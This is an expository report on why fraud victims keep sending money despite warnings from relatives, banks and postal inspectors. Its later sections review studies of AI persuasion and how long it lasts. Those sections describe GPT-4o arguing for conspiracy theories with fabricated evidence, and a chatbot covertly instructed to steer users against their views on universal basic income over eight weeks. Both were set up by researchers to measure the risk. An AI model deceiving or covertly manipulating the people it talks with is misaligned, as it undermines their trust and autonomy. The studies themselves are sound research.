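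The conversation may also move somewhere more private. The victims in Wang's study met the fraudsters in places such as Facebook and dating apps, and some then began to talk to them daily by phone and text. Friends and moderators on the original site can't see those messages. Fraudsters can also remove evidence. The fake investigator in *Winning and losing* persuaded the woman to send him much of her paperwork, which made it harder for the real police to investigate.

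By the time relatives find out, the victim may have lost a great deal of money. The FINRA Foundation describes how families' shock and confusion turn into conflict almost at once, sometimes ending communication for good. DeLiema warns that scammers are already trying to separate victims from their families, and that blame makes the separation worse. If a fraudster has told the victim that the family won't understand, a furious son or daughter seems to confirm it. The relatives are right about the fraud, but the argument leaves the fraudster as the only person the victim can talk to about it without a fight.

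DeLiema therefore advises relatives to build trust before they ask pointed questions. Pratkanis suggests finding the person the victim is most willing to listen to, such as a favourite relative, a doctor or a church leader. That person may even be a stranger. One victim in *Winning and losing* kept the fraud from her family but told the police about it, because she found it easier to talk to people she had no personal connection with. So a victim can be cut off from relatives on this one subject and still accept some outside help.

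This sequence combines different people's recollections, and few of them can establish what came first. Anne's husband may have been lonely before the letters arrived, and the quarrels may have made it worse. It is also unclear how much of the isolation fraudsters plan. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) notes that research on romance baiting has concentrated on victims' experiences, leaving a gap in what is known about how scammers are trained. In a commentary quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, Jacob Stanley and David Smith argue that researchers need to study scams in real time because vulnerability "unfolds over time". Dated messages and bank records would show whether a victim withdrew from relatives before or after the fraudster criticised them.

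### The comparison with coercive control

Coercive control is a pattern of abuse in which someone dominates a partner by isolating them, monitoring them, controlling their money and punishing disobedience, with or without physical violence. *Understanding Romance Fraud* (Cross, Dragiewicz and Richards, 2018) applied research on domestic violence to interviews with 21 Australian victims and argued that romance fraudsters use similar psychological abuse to keep people paying. *Distort, Extort, Deceive and Exploit* (Carter, 2021) studied the language of a romance fraud and also drew parallels with coercive control.

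The comparison suggests that a victim who has doubts may still send money to keep the peace if a supposed partner becomes cold or threatens to leave whenever the victim hesitates. Asking the victim privately how confident they are, and what they fear will happen if they refuse, would help to distinguish belief from pressure.

Coercion is most obvious in "digital arrest" scams, in which callers pose as police officers and accuse the victim of a crime. The victim need not be elderly or looking for love or a prize. Hanoch and colleagues describe Ruchika Tandon, a 44-year-old neurologist at a leading Indian hospital. Callers made her take leave from work and kept her under constant surveillance until she had transferred about $300,000.

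Most romance fraudsters have less power over their victims than an abusive partner at home does, because they usually can't hurt them physically and don't share a house or children with them. Yet cutting off contact doesn't always end the scam. Helm, who now works with a charity that campaigns against romance scams, has met families who took control of a victim's money and monitored everything they did online, only for the victim to find another way to continue. The fraudster's pressure is unlikely to fully explain why a victim would go to that much trouble to get back in touch.

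## What happens when banks and officials step in

Relatives often discover a fraud late, and may have only the victim's word that it has ended. Banks can see payments as customers make them, and police and postal inspectors sometimes can too. They can warn a victim during the fraud, then check whether the victim pays again.

### Romance-fraud victims and their banks

For its October 2025 review, the FCA examined how six banks and payment firms had handled 60 confirmed romance frauds, with losses from £100 to £428,249. In 42% of the cases, victims gave the firm misleading explanations, often under the fraudster's influence. Some said they had met the fraudster in person or described a long relationship. One gave the firm fabricated documents. The FCA's summary of the review, *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams*, suggests that victims may be "under the spell" of the fraudster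 and reluctant to accept the truth.

A customer's lie to the bank is weak evidence that they believe the relationship is real, though. They might be convinced and see the bank as an obstacle, but they might also be following the fraudster's instructions or acting out of fear. One victim in the review had received threats of violence. The other 58% did not necessarily tell the truth either, because firms that overlooked suspicious payments had no reason to ask about them. The firm whose customer made 403 payments admitted it had not identified the sustained, out-of-character activity. Another firm missed six payments abroad totalling more than £131,000.

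Some customers were candid, and staff still approved their payments. One told staff that they wanted to send cryptocurrency to Iraq because their "partner" in the military could accept nothing else. Despite clear signs of romance fraud, including screenshots of the conversations, staff approved the payment without challenge. Staff intervened four times and failed to identify the fraud each time. Anyone who saw only the payment record might conclude that this customer had resisted four warnings, when staff had not recognised the scam.

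Another customer went into a branch to make 15 international payments, totalling £190,000, and claimed to be buying property in their country of origin. Staff didn't ask for paperwork or question why the money was going to accounts in different names. In a third case, the victim's father reported the fraud to a local branch, which took no action. The fraud continued for nearly 18 months and cost £121,000. Firms were sometimes reluctant to act on relatives' warnings because the customer had not authorised those relatives to deal with the account.

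Other victims continued despite more serious efforts to stop them. After several interventions failed, one firm considered whether closing a customer's account would cause further harm, then closed it. Firms also told the FCA that the Banking Protocol, under which they alert police to suspected fraud, doesn't always work while the fraudster still has influence over the customer. Discovering an earlier fraud had not stopped the 15% of customers who had been defrauded before from being defrauded again.

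The FCA looked only at cases in which someone had lost money, so its findings don't show how often victims resist a warning. It acknowledges that firms stop many romance frauds. If banks stopped 900 out of 1,000 attempted frauds, a review of the other 100 would contain only failures. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody has recognised yet, whose victims may believe in them most firmly.

### What helped victims see the fraud

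In several of the FCA's more successful cases, staff gave the victim something to check. One staff member shared online resources and case studies about romance scams and encouraged the victim to look for similarities with their own experience. In a follow-up call, the victim confirmed their suspicions, and the firm prevented further losses. Other staff recommended reverse image searches, which can reveal that a profile photo belongs to someone else, or helped victims with online checks that disproved the fraudster's stories. Victims could examine this evidence themselves and didn't have to take the bank's word over that of someone they loved.

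Delays helped too. When one customer tried to make five payments to the same new recipient in a day, the firm's monitoring system held the last two for manual review, which prevented further losses. Some firms required customers to speak to staff before a risky payment could go through. One firm that relied heavily on standardised chat scripts had poor outcomes in nearly all the cases the FCA reviewed. That makes sense if interventions work mainly by asking about inconsistencies in the particular victim's story, which a script can't anticipate.

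Persuading someone can also take a long time. One firm called a victim 11 times over six weeks. The FCA praises the firm for trying to break the fraudster's hold and restore the victim's confidence, but doesn't say how the victim's beliefs changed during the calls.

In the most worrying cases, firms limited how much customers could transfer in a day, stopped them from adding new payees or temporarily blocked online banking so that they had to phone. These restrictions can protect someone who still believes the fraudster. But if the payments stop, the bank's records would look the same whether the customer had stopped believing the fraudster or just couldn't pay.

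The FCA's examples don't show which of these methods works best, because nobody compared similar victims who received different kinds of help. GASA's *What Really Works in Preventing Fraud Against Older Adults?*, a summary of a 2026 study of practitioners' views, favours strong intervention by banks and personalised education, but says that "high-quality evaluation is badly needed".

### A randomised trial of warning letters

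In a randomised trial on American mail fraud, Langton and colleagues divided the 2,857 households whose payments postal inspectors had recently intercepted into three groups. The control group got their payments back with a yellow "Return to Sender" sticker and no explanation.

In March 2023, the second group received a single letter from the US Postal Inspection Service. It said that inspectors had stopped a payment to "scammers running a criminal mail fraud operation", and that their details might be on a list that scammers trade. The back listed common tricks, such as fake seals and demands to act right away.

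The third group received the same letter with a brochure, followed by four more mailings about two weeks apart. These included a newspaper with a crossword and stories about former victims, a brochure about who the scammers were and how they used the money, and a thank-you card. The mailings invited people to become "Fraud Fighters" who report scams and warn their neighbours, a role much like that of the British "mail marshal" who collected her scam letters for trading standards officers. The researchers avoided calling recipients victims because earlier research suggested the word could threaten people's self-image and make the message backfire.

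The researchers removed every address where mail had bounced, leaving 2,253. Postal inspectors then spent four months watching for new payments to suspected scammers.

| Group | Households | Paid again within four months | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 766 | 219 (28.6%) | – |
| Single letter | 763 | 200 (26.2%) | −2.4 points |
| Letter plus series | 724 | 170 (23.5%) | −5.1 points |

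The published article, *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), reports that the full series of mailings produced a fall of five percentage points, with a p-value of 0.029. If the mailings had done nothing, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts in the table runs from 0.7 to 9.6 points, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate.

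The evidence for the single letter is weaker. The same calculation gives a range from a 6.8-point reduction to a 2.1-point increase, so the letter may have had no effect. The trial also did not establish that the series works better than one letter, since the 2.7-point gap between the two groups could easily be chance. The researchers had hoped for 10,000 addresses, which would have given much more precise answers, but scam mail declined during the pandemic and the inspectors struggled to keep someone in the job of monitoring outgoing mail at JFK Airport.

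The trial also can't show how long the effect lasted, because monitoring ended in late July, only about two and a half months after the final mailing in early May. Inspectors had planned to supply another two months of data, but the airport post fell vacant again.

The households that paid most often may not have changed. Among those already in the scammers' old databases, 17.7% of the control group and 11.7% of the series group made exactly one payment during the four months, while 13.9% of each group made two or more. Some people may have gone from two payments to one, replacing others who had gone from one to none, and Langton and colleagues found no significant difference in the overall distribution of payments. Still, there is no sign here that the mailings reduced the frequent payment that distinguishes chronic victims.

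### Two figures for the same result

Other accounts of the trial make the result sound larger. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema) describes a 22% reduction in the risk of paying again. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) puts the reduction at 22.4% for the series and 8.6% for the single letter.

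A fall of five percentage points is a relative fall of 22% only if about 23% of the control group paid again, compared with 18% of the series group. But the final report gives rates of 28.6% and 23.5%, a relative fall of 17.9%.

The difference probably comes from which households the researchers counted. Before they removed addresses with bounced mail, the control group had 952 households and the series group had 953. Dividing the same numbers of payers by these totals gives 23.0% and 17.8%, a relative fall of 22%. This assumes that none of the removed households paid again. The published p-value fits the smaller groups left after the removals, where the relative fall is 17.9%.

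The absolute fall is about five percentage points either way. At the final report's rates, about 71 of every 100 households would have made no detected payment even if they had received no letter. The series of letters seems to have stopped another five from paying, and about 23 or 24 paid again anyway.

Some of those households may have missed the warning rather than rejected it. In a later survey, only about a third of respondents in the two groups that had been sent the letter remembered receiving it. (The final report's text puts the share at about 60%, but its table gives roughly that figure for those who did *not* remember it.) Someone else in the household may have opened the letter or thrown it away. To measure resistance, researchers would have to know that the person who kept paying had read and understood the warning.

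It's also unclear from the survey whom the mailings helped. Among households that returned it, 58 of the 154 in the series group had paid again (38%), compared with 64 of the 190 in the control group (34%). The difference isn't good evidence that the series made anyone worse off, because the numbers are small and the mailings could have influenced who answered the survey.

### Western Australia's letters

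In Western Australia, officials have written to suspected fraud victims since 2013 under a scheme called Project Sunbird. Police start with records of money transfers to Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. According to *Project Sunbird flying high*, by the state's scam-warning service, WA ScamNet, analysts rule out transfers with innocent explanations, such as business payments or money that African residents send to relatives. Most of the remaining senders are in fake relationships with people they met online. Officials first write to the household, then to the sender by name if the transfers continue.

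WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review* reports that 78% of people who received a first letter in 2014–15 stopped sending money to these countries over the next three months. After further monitoring, the figure fell to 72% because some had started again. Of those who received a second letter, 62% stopped at first, but the figure fell to 50% after further monitoring. Many people who had continued after one warning therefore stopped after another, though the relapses suggest that a three-month check is too short.

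An earlier set of results also counted people who cut back without stopping. Officials sent 1,969 first letters between March 2013 and July 2014. The Conversation's *How to tackle cyber crime before people even know they're a victim* reports that 66% of recipients stopped sending money and another 14% sent less. After a second letter, 44% stopped and 33% sent less. Australia's federal consumer regulator tried a similar approach in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory. About 60% of the people it wrote to stopped for at least six weeks, according to Computerworld's *ACCC intervenes to stop scam victims sending money overseas*.

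Neither Australian scheme had a control group, so these figures are hard to compare with the American ones, though they seem far more impressive. In the American study, 74% of households made no detected payment after being sent a single letter, compared with 71% of the control group, which received no letter. A high stopping rate is therefore not enough to show that the Australian letters had a larger effect, though they may well have, since they went to people in different kinds of fraud.

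The percentages may also understate how many people kept paying. About a third of the 4,708 letters sent by the end of 2015 were follow-ups, roughly one for every two first letters. If 64% to 72% of people had stopped for good after the first letter, sending one follow-up to each of the others would have required noticeably fewer. Perhaps some people received several follow-ups, or started paying again after officials stopped checking.

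Others may have paid by a different route. *Fraudsters change tactics as a crackdown cuts some losses* (Cross, 2016) notes that the scheme tracked transfers to only five countries. Fraudsters had begun asking victims to send money to other countries, including some in Asia, or to Australian bank accounts, from which they quickly moved it abroad. Police had also heard of victims sending prepaid debit cards. Some victims who knew the risks of sending money overseas felt safer paying into an Australian account, but they were still defrauded.

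SBS's *Broome scam victims 'need convincing'* describes detectives preparing to visit 20 people in the town of Broome who had sent a total of $76,684 to Africa and had already been warned by letter. According to WA ScamNet's *Project Sunbird*, officials often need a lot of time to convince someone that they have been defrauded.

In a few cases, victims put other people's money at risk. One man took at least $200,000 from others under the guise of an investment scheme and sent it to criminals overseas. He broke a legally enforceable promise to stop taking money, and the authorities sought orders against him in the state's Supreme Court. A court order can limit this behaviour even if the person still expects the investment to pay off.

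### Why people stopped, or didn't

Before the letter trial, Langton and colleagues interviewed three former mail-fraud victims and two adult children of victims. One victim did not know it was a scam until the Postal Inspection Service made contact, and said a letter about the investigation would have made them stop right away. This person seems to have kept paying only because they did not know about the fraud.

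One victim believed there was a small chance of winning, like the British man who kept posting £5 as a long-odds gamble, and would have stopped sooner if they had learned there was none. Another suspected that the letters were fraudulent but was so "addicted to daydreaming" about the winnings that they ignored their instincts.

Two interviewees thought that knowing the money went to criminals would have been a reason to stop. That argument could work even on someone who still hoped to win, because it is about where the money goes rather than the chance of winning. The trial's later mailings used it, but combined it with so many other messages that the results can't show whether it helped.

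All of these people had already recognized the fraud, and most were guessing how they would have reacted to information they didn't have at the time. Postal inspectors also helped select them, partly by judging who was likely to take part. Their answers are more useful as explanations to test than as evidence about chronic victims in general.

Victims may find it easier to stop responding to scams for good once they have stopped for a while. Victims said the scam mail declined quickly once they stopped answering it. In one case, an adult child took over a parent's mail while the parent recovered from surgery. Nobody replied to the scam letters, and within a few months they stopped coming, without the parent having to change their mind. If the parent later sent no more money, a researcher might credit a lasting change of belief when the real reason was that the letters had stopped.

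The interviews also suggest that people who hide a fraud aren't always certain it is real. Some victims kept quiet out of embarrassment or because they were waiting for the winnings to arrive. Some kept quiet so that no one would talk them out of responding, which suggests they thought a good argument might succeed.

A helper can't safely infer what victims believe from what they pay or say. The customer who described the Iraq payments was candid but still deceived, and the daydreaming victim paid despite having doubts. A truthful answer can also mislead if the person doesn't recognise the fraud. This may have happened with some of the people on the inspectors' list who told DeLiema and colleagues that they had experienced no fraud in the past year.

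Langton and DeLiema recommend that practitioners be firm and direct about the risks, avoid blame, and explain how persuasive scammers can be. The trial didn't compare tones, so it can't confirm that this works better than a harsher approach. A letter also can't respond to a victim's particular reasons for believing, whereas a bank employee can, and AI systems do so in experiments on correcting false beliefs.

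Most people who answered the survey's questions about the letter seemed to welcome the warning. About 85% wanted another alert if they responded to a scam again, and very few were angry at the inspectors. Yet roughly 70% had not talked to anyone about the scam.

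## One AI conversation, measured again weeks or months later

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested a chatbot that, unlike a warning letter, could answer each person's own reasons for a belief. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to describe it and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk one group out of the belief over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats.

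Belief in the theory fell by about 20%. In the first of the two main experiments, it fell 16.8 points more on a 0-to-100 scale in the persuaded group than in the control group. More than a quarter of the persuaded group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

The researchers asked the participants in that experiment about the theory again ten days and two months later. The average change between the end of the chat and the two-month survey was 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to 2.3, so the effect can't have decayed much. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

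Costello and colleagues think their results count against a common explanation among psychologists, that people hold conspiracy beliefs to meet needs such as feeling in control or unique. If that were right, facts would be nearly useless against these beliefs, but the chatbot mostly offered evidence and still reduced belief. It worked less well on people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world. Their belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3 to 11.4.

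The researchers call some of these beliefs deeply entrenched because people held them strongly or cared about them a lot. But many strongly held beliefs gave way when challenged in the chat, so they were less entrenched than they looked. The participants were also paid survey-takers. The researchers caution that people who are active in conspiracy groups might respond differently, and the same could be true of someone who has already sent thousands of pounds to a fraudster.

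Later trials have confirmed the immediate effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an average reduction of 0.45 SD in conspiracy beliefs across nine trials. There is less evidence that the effect lasts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers experiments that began within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about both events. When the researchers asked about other conspiracy theories one to two months later, only some of their analyses showed lower belief.

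A lasting correction is also poor evidence that an AI could create a lasting false belief as easily. Someone who stops believing in a conspiracy theory can find many other sources that support the new view, while a fraud victim has to keep believing despite objections from banks, police and relatives.

### Political opinions

Changes in political opinion have faded faster. In one of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, argue for positions on UK policy, and questioned participants again a month later. By then, 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. The researchers call this durable, which is fair in that the effect was still clearly present, but more than half of it had gone.

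*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment that compared a chatbot with human persuasion in arguing for more generous treatment of immigrants. Both effects were still detectable five weeks later, when 3,412 people answered the follow-up survey. There was no detectable difference between the two, either initially or at follow-up.

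The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders. The humans included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI models were more persuasive than each of these groups. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again.

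| Persuader | Effect right after | Effect 5–10 months later | 95% confidence interval, later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

At follow-up, 14% of AI's effect and 5% of the human effect remained, but this is weak evidence that AI persuasion fades more slowly. The confidence interval for the human effect extends up to 1.9 points, which would be 26% of the original effect. AI's later advantage may come from its larger effect at the start. The researchers also had not preregistered the follow-up (published a plan for it in advance).

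An effect of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale is small, but it is useful evidence that some opinions really changed, because people who had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would be unlikely to still be doing so months later.

People who had just talked to an AI about Save the Children donated 21 pence more of their £1 bonus than the control group, and people who had talked to a professional canvasser donated about 7 pence more. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

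### The number of factual claims

Much of AI's immediate advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it makes. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models one of eight persuasion strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and giving facts and evidence. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

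In 2026 they tested this explanation by holding the AI to roughly human speed and message length. The models normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas the elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which left the AI level with debaters who had received coaching and practised against it. The limits changed the length, speed and content of the messages all at once, so the test can't isolate the role of the claims. But the number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words.

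Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments, pushing models to give more facts made some of them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when using the facts-and-evidence strategy, compared with 78% when using other strategies.

Accuracy does make a difference. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of and had GPT-4o argue either for or against it. Arguments for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, the rise was 4.6 points, while arguments against the theory remained about as effective. Yet the average number of relevant, checkable claims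 per conversation barely changed, from 12.6 to 12.0. Arguments for the theories probably became less persuasive because nearly all the theories were false, so the model had less good evidence to use in their favour.

None of these experiments tested whether arguments with more claims have longer-lasting effects. Their effects might instead fade sooner, because opinions tend to last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments, and a stream of long, instant messages leaves little time for that. But in the 2026 follow-up, the AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'.

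Factual claims may also matter less in frauds like the one against Joyce, whose online suitors won her over with attention.

### Misconceptions and intellectual humility

In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who strongly believed a myth about psychology, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. One group discussed their strongest misconception with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. Another group read a textbook-style passage on the subject, and a third had a neutral chat. The table shows average belief among people who answered all four surveys.

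| Average belief, 0–100 | Before | Right after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Neutral chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the gap between the tutor and neutral groups narrowed over the two months mostly because belief fell in the neutral group, rather than because the correction wore off. In its model, which includes all 375 participants, the gap shrank from 36.6 points to 20.8. Belief rose by 6.0 points in the tutored group and fell by 9.8 in the neutral group, where nobody had tried to correct it, so the neutral group accounted for about 62% of the narrowing.

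Regression to the mean may explain part of that fall. The researchers chose whichever of 16 statements each person had rated highest. Some of those ratings would have been unusually high by chance and would tend to be lower the next time. This drop may not have appeared right after the chat because people still remembered their first answer.

The 20.8-point gap is still the best estimate of how much the tutor had changed beliefs after two months, compared with a neutral chat. By that measure, retention was 57%. In the table, the tutored group's belief in the myth fell by 39 points and then rose by 5, so the group kept almost nine-tenths of its original drop. The 57% figure therefore doesn't mean that the group had gone 43% of the way back to the myth.

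Unequal dropout makes the split less certain. By two months, 20% of the neutral group had dropped out, compared with 12% of the tutored group and 8% of the textbook group. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues tested how the split would change if the missing neutral participants had believed the myth more strongly than they had assumed in the model. The neutral group accounted for 39% to 64% of the narrowing, depending on the assumptions.

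The reanalysis also casts doubt on the original finding that the tutor and textbook groups had "converged somewhat" by two months. The tutor's lead was 9.8 points at first and 8.2 at the end, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Corbett and Tangen had suggested that the conversation made the facts feel easy to take in, which persuaded people quickly but not deeply. If the tutor's lead didn't shrink, there is less for that theory to explain.

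Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, had an AI lead people through questions about the limits of their own knowledge, while a control group had an unrelated conversation of the same length. Immediately afterward, the dialogue had raised participants' ratings of their own intellectual humility by 0.187 points more than the control conversation on a 7-point scale, and the difference was the same 14 days later.

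This is weaker evidence of durability than it sounds. The confidence interval for the change between the two surveys runs from −0.09 to 0.09 points, so up to about half of the effect could have disappeared. An effect that fell at a steady rate to 40% of its original size in a month would have lost about a third by day 14, a loss this trial couldn't rule out. Participants also rated themselves after a conversation about the value of humility, which may have made a humble answer more attractive.

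The average effect in the trial was spread unevenly. Most people changed little or not at all, but about 14.5% of those who had the dialogue improved by more than measurement error would normally explain, compared with 4.5% of the control group.

### How quickly the effect fades

A half-life, the time an effect takes to fall by half, makes it easier to compare follow-ups at different delays. If the half-life *h* is constant, the share of the effect left after *t* months is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*), so *h* = *t* × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ share left).

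For the 2025 political experiment, *t* is one month. With 36% of the effect left, the half-life is 0.693 ÷ 1.022, or about 0.7 months, and with 42% left it is about 0.8 months. In the 2026 experiments, the AI effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median delay of ten months, so the half-life is 6.93 ÷ 1.915, or about 3.6 months.

The table also includes the AI tutor, compared with the neutral chat, and a short test by Velez and colleagues. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either positive about it or balanced. The positive chatbot shifted opinions by 0.168 SD, and the difference three weeks later was 0.101 SD.

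| Source | Subject | Delay | Share left | Half-life if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% | 0.9 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK policy | 1 month | 36–42% | 0.7–0.8 months |
| Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues | Psychology myths | 2 months | 57% | 2.5 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | UK policy | 10 months (median) | 14% | 3.6 months |

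No single half-life fits both political studies. With a half-life of 0.8 months, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.002 points in ten months, far too small for a survey to detect. With a half-life of 3.6 months, 82% of the effect would remain after one month, about twice the measured share.

The obvious explanation is that much of the effect disappears quickly and the rest fades slowly. If about 40% is left after one month and 14% after ten, the half-life over the nine months between is roughly six months. The part lost early might come from arguments that convinced people only until they forgot them, and the rest from opinions that had really changed.

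This pattern is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models, issues and participants. The half-life of 3.6 months is also imprecise. The confidence interval for the later effect gives a range of about 2.0 to 5.1 months, though even the low end is more than twice the one-month estimates. Some participants answered after only five months, but if all of them had, the half-life would still be 1.8 months.

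The tutor study provides a rough check because it followed the same people at several points. The gap between the tutor and neutral groups had a half-life of about 1.1 months over the first ten days and more than three months after that, which fits the fast-then-slow pattern. But the tutored group's belief didn't rise in the first ten days. The early narrowing came from the neutral group, so a gap can shrink quickly without anyone forgetting what they learned.

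Differences between people could also produce a fast early loss. Suppose one person in seven keeps the whole change in opinion for good and the other six lose theirs within weeks. The average effect would drop steeply and then level off at 14% of its original size, the share left in the 2026 follow-up. The same share would be left if everyone had kept a seventh of their original change, and the published averages can't distinguish the two cases.

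### What follow-up surveys leave out

Most follow-up surveys do not challenge what the AI told people, but the 2026 conspiracy experiments did. When the AI had misled people, Costello and colleagues told them so and used a second conversation to correct its false claims.

One participant started out 49% confident that the government uses chemtrails, supposed chemicals in aircraft vapour trails, to control people's behaviour. This confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. Across everyone in that experiment whom the AI had tried to convince, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level.

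These new beliefs were easy to correct, but the conditions favored correction because the beliefs were only minutes old and the researchers admitted the deception. A fraudster makes no such admission and may have spent months preparing the victim to resist warnings. Correcting people immediately was responsible, but it means the experiment can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

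Attitude surveys also don't measure whether anyone acted on a new opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), persuasive AI conversations made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition in one comparison and 19.7 points more likely in another. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of facts are less effective at getting people to take political action. So a remaining attitude shift of 1.9 points is weak evidence of what those people would do.

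About 4,055 people took part in the 2026 attitude experiments, and roughly a third of them did not complete the follow-up. Return rates were similar for people who had talked to AI and people who had talked to humans, which makes that comparison fairer. Even so, the results could be missing a small group whose views had changed dramatically.

Finally, the persuader usually makes no further contact after the conversation. When participants in the donation experiment received their second £1, no canvasser or chatbot had just appealed to them again. Mail-scam operators, by contrast, kept writing, and the most frequent payers typically sent money again within about three weeks. Finding that one appeal had no lasting effect therefore doesn't show that repeated appeals would fail.

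Even an effect that fades quickly can build up if the next conversation comes soon enough. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of any shift survives to the next month. With one conversation a month, the total shift would be 10 points right after the first, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and would level off just below 17. If the conversations were weekly and the effect faded at a steady rate, the total would level off at about 52. These totals would be right only if later conversations were as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful, since people may tire of the arguments or have little further to move.

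## Repeated contact with a persuasive AI: eight weeks and one week

Persuasive conversations can build on one another only if people keep having them. In an eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues found that most people rarely had them, even with a chatbot that looked for every natural opening to start one. The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads like the commercial ones. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 3,160 people took part in the main experiment.

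Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the service, which the researchers paid them to use for weekly tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. People who already used another AI could bring over their preferences. Average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Most persuasion experiments use a chatbot that is new to the participant, whereas a romance fraudster often spends weeks on the relationship before asking for money.

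The researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group (1,422 people), the chatbot was instructed to argue against each participant's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The control group (1,106) used the same chatbot without that instruction. The third group (632) did too, but also had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey. Everyone could earn $4 a week by having at least ten conversations.

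UBI seemed a good subject for hidden persuasion because few Americans have firm views about it and it is relevant whenever someone mentions jobs, bills or automation. The chatbot could raise it at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if it fit naturally.

### A tenth of the effect of one open conversation

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
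| Effect on opinion of UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a simulated vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It is statistically significant under the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues registered in advance, which covers only movement in the direction the chatbot argued. The one-point shift in the simulated vote could easily be due to chance.

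The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, both of which were capable of persuasion. In a separate test before the launch, a single persuasive conversation about UBI moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

Timing accounts for some of the tenfold gap. People in the third group answered the questions right after their open conversation, while someone in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues therefore looked at the 24% of respondents who, in the day before the survey, had written something that gave the chatbot an opening to mention UBI. Among them, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, or about 0.14 SD for those to whom the chatbot had argued its side. That is two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. When the window was widened to seven days, the 0.099 SD effect fell to 0.059 SD.

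This pattern suggests that each mention had a modest effect that soon wore off, but the researchers warn against treating it as causal. They planned the analysis after seeing the results, and people who discuss money or work the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

### How much persuasion people received

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered UBI at least once.

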